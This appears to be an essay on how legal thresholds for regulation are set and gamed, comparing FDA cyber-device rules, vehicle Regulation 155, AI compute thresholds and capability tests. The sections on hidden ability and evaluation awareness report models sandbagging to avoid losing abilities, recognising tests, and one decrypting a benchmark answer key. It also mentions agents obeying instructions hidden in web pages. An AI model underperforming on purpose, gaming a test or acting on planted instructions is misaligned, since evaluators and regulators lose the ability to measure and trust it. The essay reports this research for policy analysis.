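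Laboratory tests can produce different results from tests of written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks related to making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model group did better on most of the individual tasks, and the overall estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial does not show that the models were harmless. The trial also took long enough that newer models were on sale when the results came out.

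Estimates of general ability have also had wide uncertainty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. A law with a 24-hour threshold could not have relied on this result to classify the model. METR attributed the noise to having too few tasks that were hard enough.

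When tests become too easy, developers rely on judgement. Anthropic's obligations depended on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and to decide this the company surveyed 16 of its own staff. None thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

#### Hidden ability

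A model may also score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it is strategic. In an experiment Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, but 34% when it could read documentation indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic ability.

Testers find such behaviour hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

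The study also found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This limits the method's use for catching deception but matters less for a capability threshold, which concerns the most a model can do. Testers need access to train the model, which outside evaluators may not have.

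#### Evaluation awareness

A model can adapt its behaviour to a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92. In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. Apollo Research saw so much of this behaviour in Opus 4.6 before its release that it did not think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

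A model's recognising that it is being tested is most damaging to tests of how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. A test of ability still gives an accurate score if the model performs as well as it can, but recognising the test makes deliberate underperformance easier.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard web-search questions, Anthropic found two cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Two cases barely change the total on BrowseComp, but on a short test of dangerous skills, a few questions can move a model across the threshold.

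## Where each kind of trigger errs

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger that AI laws target, but their results come late and have wide margins of error. Checking whether a trailer has a control unit gives a certain result early, though it shows little about how exposed the trailer is. The table compares these two triggers with FDA's test and with training compute.

| | FDA: software and connectivity | Regulation 155: category and control unit | Training compute | Capability level |
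|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | What the device contains and what it can reach | The vehicle's class and its parts | Operations used in training | What the model can do |
| When a company can know the answer | During design, after mapping the connections | At the start of design | Before training, as an estimate | After training, sometimes long after release |
| Who decides | The manufacturer, then FDA's reviewers, then a court if they disagree | The approval authority | The developer, from its own records | The developer, or the European Commission if it designates the model |
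| How a company can avoid it | Leave out every connector, or put off changes that need a filing | Build without a control unit, or for an unlisted category | Train less, distil, or use more compute when the model answers | Test little or badly |
| Who can change it | Congress for the definition, FDA for its reading | The countries that apply the Regulation | The European Commission in the EU, the legislature in California | The developer for its own framework, the European Commission for EU benchmarks |

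*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide companies into groups. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Regulation 155 and the compute thresholds favor what officials can measure, capability levels favor what should attract scrutiny, and FDA's test falls in between.

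### An FDA-style test for AI models

If a law made developers assess every AI model that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, it would cover nearly every deployed model. Most run on a company's servers and answer requests over the internet. A model that runs on a customer's own laptop would qualify because the laptop can connect to the internet, which is how FDA staff have reasoned about programs for analysing scans. The developer of an email service's spam filter would have the same duties as the developer of the strongest model on the market.

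In July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and another 126 that might exceed it. An FDA-style test would cover all of these and the far larger number of small models that people share online.

Connectivity is a useful criterion for devices because some of them, such as the sealed oxygen concentrator, lack it. It hardly distinguishes one deployed AI model from another, and many of the harms that AI laws address depend little on it. Someone who has downloaded a capable model can run it on a computer that never goes online and ask it for help with a weapon.

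The test suits some AI products better than others. An AI agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as sending email, may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. This is the same kind of threat as a forged command to an insulin pump. A test of whether strangers' text can reach the model, and whether the model can then act on other systems, would separate an agent with access to a bank account from a program that only summarises documents.

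### A category list for AI models

Regulation 155 can rely on a list of vehicle categories because they depend on features that rarely change after production, such as the number of wheels and whether the vehicle carries people or goods. The control unit is also part of the vehicle, so the authority can check for it once.

AI models are harder to sort because a developer can add images and speech to a language model in its next version, and a customer can connect the model to tools its developer never considered. If a law listed "models that can run code", a developer could sell a model without that function and leave its customers to add it. The duty would then depend on what customers add, which the developer does not control or see.

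A category can work if it depends on something fixed during training. President Biden's 2023 executive order used such a category when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a general model trained on the same sequences and a much larger amount of ordinary text would fall outside the category, because most of its training data would not be biological, even if it had learned as much biology.

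Stable classes can also separate products that pose the same risk, as the European Commission found with the pedal cycles in category L1e and ordinary e-bikes. Those categories were drawn up before hacking was a concern. A list of AI model types that legislators wrote today would reflect present concerns, but it would become outdated as the products changed.

### A number for medical devices

A legislator would need a measure of attack risk to write a numerical threshold for devices. FDA tells manufacturers that they cannot calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Past failures are a reasonable guide to how often a battery will overheat, but attackers look for weaknesses. A device that nobody has attacked for ten years may become a target the week after a researcher publishes a flaw. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers assess how easily someone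 could exploit each vulnerability.

The things a regulator could count are poor measures of cybersecurity risk. Counting connectors would rank a bedside monitor with six sockets above an insulin pump with one radio. Counting known vulnerabilities would favour the manufacturer that had looked for them least. The software risk level that FDA uses elsewhere would also be a poor measure, because the agency warns that a device with high software risk may have low cybersecurity risk, and the reverse. A published threshold would also help attackers, who could expect weaker protection on devices below it.

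Nobody can calculate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from historical data either. Compute thresholds avoid the problem by counting training compute, an input that tends to increase with a model's ability. The relationship is loose, but it lets a regulator roughly guess a model's ability before anyone builds it. No comparable input is known for devices. The British small-series limit for vehicles is also a number, but it is unrelated to how likely an attack is.

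A capability level is easier to apply to devices. An engineer can use a pump's design to work out the largest dose it could deliver, and so the worst an attacker could do to its wearer. The level is harder to set for devices that do little harm individually but more together. FDA asks manufacturers for a "multi-patient harm view", and gives the example of bedside monitors on one network that all restart at once when the ward has too few staff to watch every patient. A test of one monitor would find only a brief interruption.

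Devices and AI models differ in what their makers need to find out. The maker of a pump knows what it does and has to work out who might interfere with it and how, while the developer of a model can guess fairly well who might misuse it but often doesn't know what it can do. Exposure is a sensible trigger for the pump because the pump is what an attacker would target. For a model, exposure matters mainly for weight theft and agent hijacking, which are only part of what the AI laws cover.

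### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

Legal scholars have long argued over whether a law should be a rule, which fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit does, or a standard, which leaves its content to be settled afterwards, as a ban on dangerous driving does. Kaplow (1992) compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule costs more to write because officials have to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict the answer, and a court has to work it out for each case. It is therefore cheaper to answer a question once, in a rule, if many people face it. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can find out what it requires.

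By this reasoning, there is a good case for using a rule for medical devices. FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route alone, and most of their manufacturers face the same questions about radios and ports. Congress wrote something closer to a standard, with phrases such as "could be vulnerable", and FDA turned much of it into a rule by listing the features that it treats as able to connect a device to the internet.

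*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds for frontier AI models on the ground that only a few companies can train them, and each does so only once or twice a year. That is a good argument that the burden on industry is small. On Kaplow's reasoning, however, it weakens the case for a fixed threshold, because an authority could examine each of so few models individually. The better argument for a fixed threshold is that developers can predict before training whether it will apply to a model, which they cannot do under a standard based on capability.

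Kaplow also questioned the common view that rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive while standards are not, because it usually compares a simple rule with a complicated standard. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters want, and a standard that courts apply crudely will also miss cases. The European Commission's instructions on which synthetic data to count are an attempt at a more detailed rule. They reduce some errors but make the total harder to calculate and check.

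### Japanese cars that gained weight

A threshold can also lead companies to change their products. In Japan, fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises, so a car just heavy enough to reach the next step has an easier target. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year, to see whether carmakers added weight to reach the easier targets.

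Among car models grouped into 10 kg weight bands, the band at each step in the government's schedule contained more than twice as many models as the bands around it. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, which buyers' tastes would not have caused.

To estimate the size of the effect, the economists fitted a smooth curve to the weights, leaving out the bands at the steps, and used it as the distribution that would have existed without the rule. Because the extra models at each step would otherwise have had different weights, they raised the curve until it contained as many models as the real market. They assumed that all the extra models would have been lighter, and concluded that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. This percentage is based on versions on sale, not cars sold, so the share of actual cars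 could be higher or lower.

Heavier cars use more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the targets, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. Economists roughly estimated the cost of the extra deaths at around $1 billion a year, a figure that depends heavily on the value they assigned to a life.

The study's findings on such rules are less negative than these results suggest. A single target for all cars is cheap to meet for small cars and very expensive for large ones, so weight classes spread the cost more evenly. In the simulations, weight classes did better than a single target alone but worse than a single target with tradable credits, which let a company that beats the target sell its surplus to one that misses it. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) gives the difference in cost as a factor of two.

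Companies don't respond to every threshold this way. Ito and Sallee cite research in which livestock farms shrank to stay below a size limit. They also cite a study of the US Clean Air Act that found factories moved to counties with looser rules, but no evidence that they stayed small to qualify for the exemption.

### Which triggers invite the same response

The Japanese carmakers knew exactly where each step was, could control weight precisely, and could apparently add it for less than the cost of improving the engine. Of the four designs, training compute comes closest to these conditions. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 150 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just above the EU threshold. If the company dropped one trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer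 apply. The model would probably be only slightly worse.

A company competing to have the best model has little reason to cut training compute to stay below the threshold, since its model will be far above it anyway. Developers just behind the leaders have the most reason to, because their models are close to the threshold. A developer might not need to cut any compute, because the European Commission allows a 30% margin in compute estimates.

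Training with less compute to stay under a threshold is the less worrying response, because it makes a somewhat weaker model. A developer can instead keep the ability and avoid the duty by moving the compute elsewhere, either by distilling a smaller model from a larger one or by letting the model work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference compute, though it still describes training thresholds as a useful first screen.

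Anyone can weigh a Japanese car, but the compute figures for AI models come from their developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking these figures in any of the three jurisdictions it reviewed. The Japanese study would also be hard to repeat for AI models. Ito and Sallee could see the clusters because the government published the weight of every car, including those just below a step. Providers notify the European Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP, so a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^24 would not appear in its records.

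The control-unit condition leaves manufacturers much less room to design around it. A carmaker can't remove every control unit and still meet modern emissions and braking rules. A trailer maker could choose mechanical brakes, but its customers would lose anti-lock braking, and at present neither the EU nor Britain requires the approval that this would avoid. Manufacturers can choose a vehicle's category more easily than its components. A company may be able to design an all-terrain vehicle as category T and avoid Regulation 155, although in the EU the Cyber Resilience Act will soon apply to it instead.

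FDA reads "cyber device" so broadly that a manufacturer can hardly design a product to avoid the definition without removing the product's service port. Critics of this over-inclusive reading tend to overlook that advantage. The filing requirement is easier to avoid, because a manufacturer can keep an old pump outside section 524B by not making the improvements that would need a 510(k). No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

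When a trigger depends on capability levels, the developer usually measures its own model and decides how often to do so. A developer that wants its model to stay below a level can run weaker tests or make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, and neither is easy to detect. Outside testing would reduce the problem if the testers had enough access and time.

Some of these responses do more damage than others. A device maker that removes a radio to avoid section 524B also removes a route for attackers, though perhaps the route for patches as well. Adding 110 kg to a car had no comparable benefit.

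### How long a correction takes

Every trigger errs somewhere, so it matters how quickly the responsible body can correct it. Officials have reconsidered three of these triggers in recent years, at very different speeds.

| | FDA's reading of "cyber device" | Regulation 155 and motorcycles | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | December 2022: Congress passes the definition | 2020: motorcycle makers ask for time to review the rule | 2023: legislators agree on 10^25 FLOP |
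| Proposal | March 2024: draft | May 2023: informal agreement; September 2023: GRVA agrees | None as of December 2026 |
| Decision | June 2025: final guidance | June 2024: adopted by GRVA's parent body | None |
| Effect | Reviewers can apply it at once | January 2025: in force; December 2027 and June 2029: compulsory in the EU | The 2023 number still applies |

FDA took 15 months to turn its draft into final guidance, although it kept most of the text. It can make minor changes much faster under its "Level 2" procedure, which lets it publish them first and take comments afterwards. RAPS reported that FDA used this procedure for the February 2026 reissue.

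UN procedure caused little of the delay for motorcycles. Once GRVA's parent body adopts an amendment, it enters into force unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). The industry's review took most of the time before that, and the EU then gave manufacturers almost three more years. Existing motorcycle types will not have to comply until nine years after the industry asked for its review.

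On paper, the compute threshold is the quickest to change. After the European Commission adopts a change, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. But a change has been under discussion since at least July 2025, when *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local companies. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In the meantime, legislators amended the AI Act but left the number unchanged.

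The delay matters more for compute thresholds than for the other two triggers. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and by a factor of about 100 in the little over four years between GRVA's agreement on motorcycles and the first compulsory date in the EU. A motorcycle designed in 2027 will have more electronics than one from 2023, but it will still have a control unit, so it will still meet the test.

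*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of the largest training runs at about six months, which would mean 64-fold growth over three years. A fixed threshold therefore becomes both more under-inclusive and more over-inclusive, and the AI Act has no formula to adjust it automatically.

Slow revision has some value for companies because they plan products years ahead. Motorcycle makers know what they must do in 2027. AI developers also know the threshold, but they can rely on it less than its age suggests because the Commission has said it may change.

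### Light duties for many or heavy duties for few

Whether a trigger's errors matter depends on the requirements it imposes. FDA's definition is very broad, but the documentation it expects grows with the risk. In its guidance, a simple thermometer without connections may need only a limited security design and few protections, while one in a safety-critical control loop needs much more. A device that connects to a cloud service should come with more diagrams of how attackers could reach it than one with only a USB port. The patch schedule also varies, and FDA contrasts a thermometer that only reports temperatures with a surgical robot.

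FDA expects less documentation for lower-risk devices, so mistakenly classifying one as a cyber device creates less work. If FDA wrongly counts a printer port as an internet connection, the manufacturer has to prepare a modest file. But Congress requires a vulnerability plan and a software bill of materials for every cyber device, however small the risk.

Scaling the requirements to risk also shifts disagreement from whether the law applies to how much it requires. The manufacturer's own risk assessment largely determines how much documentation it must submit, so a company can reduce its work by making its device safer or by describing it as safer. Ito and Sallee's model suggests that a gradual scale replaces the strong incentive to distort near each step with a weaker one for everybody. FDA can challenge optimistic assessments because its reviewers read each submission before the device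 goes on sale.

Regulation 155 takes nearly the opposite approach. Even small manufacturers must bear the fixed cost of the management system it requires, which creates pressure for exemptions, such as those for pedal cycles in the EU and small-series cars in Britain. Exempt companies have no duty under the Regulation, though their vehicles may still be open to attack.

Most AI laws impose heavy duties on a small number of models, though several have tiers of duties. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above the EU's threshold for lighter duties and just over 30 above its threshold for heavier ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold over time to keep the group of covered companies small, and giving participants access to the newest AI chips, which are scarce, so that companies want to join.

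A broad trigger for AI models would depend on a brief first screening. As an invented example, suppose a compute threshold selects 30 of 300 models, and a full assessment of each takes 100 units of work, for a total of 3,000. A broad trigger would instead screen all 300 and fully assess the 20 that look most dangerous. Those 20 assessments would take 2,000 units, so to keep the total below 3,000, each screening would have to take less than about 3.3 units, or a thirtieth of a full assessment. The quality of such a brief screening matters a great deal. A good one can find a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but if developers can pass it by testing carelessly, the broad trigger will find little that the compute threshold would miss.

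Someone would also have to read the screening results. FDA already had reviewers and required submissions for most connected devices when Congress added the cybersecurity duties. The EU does not require approval before a company releases an AI model, so its AI Office would have to check hundreds of assessments without being able to delay a release over unsatisfactory answers.
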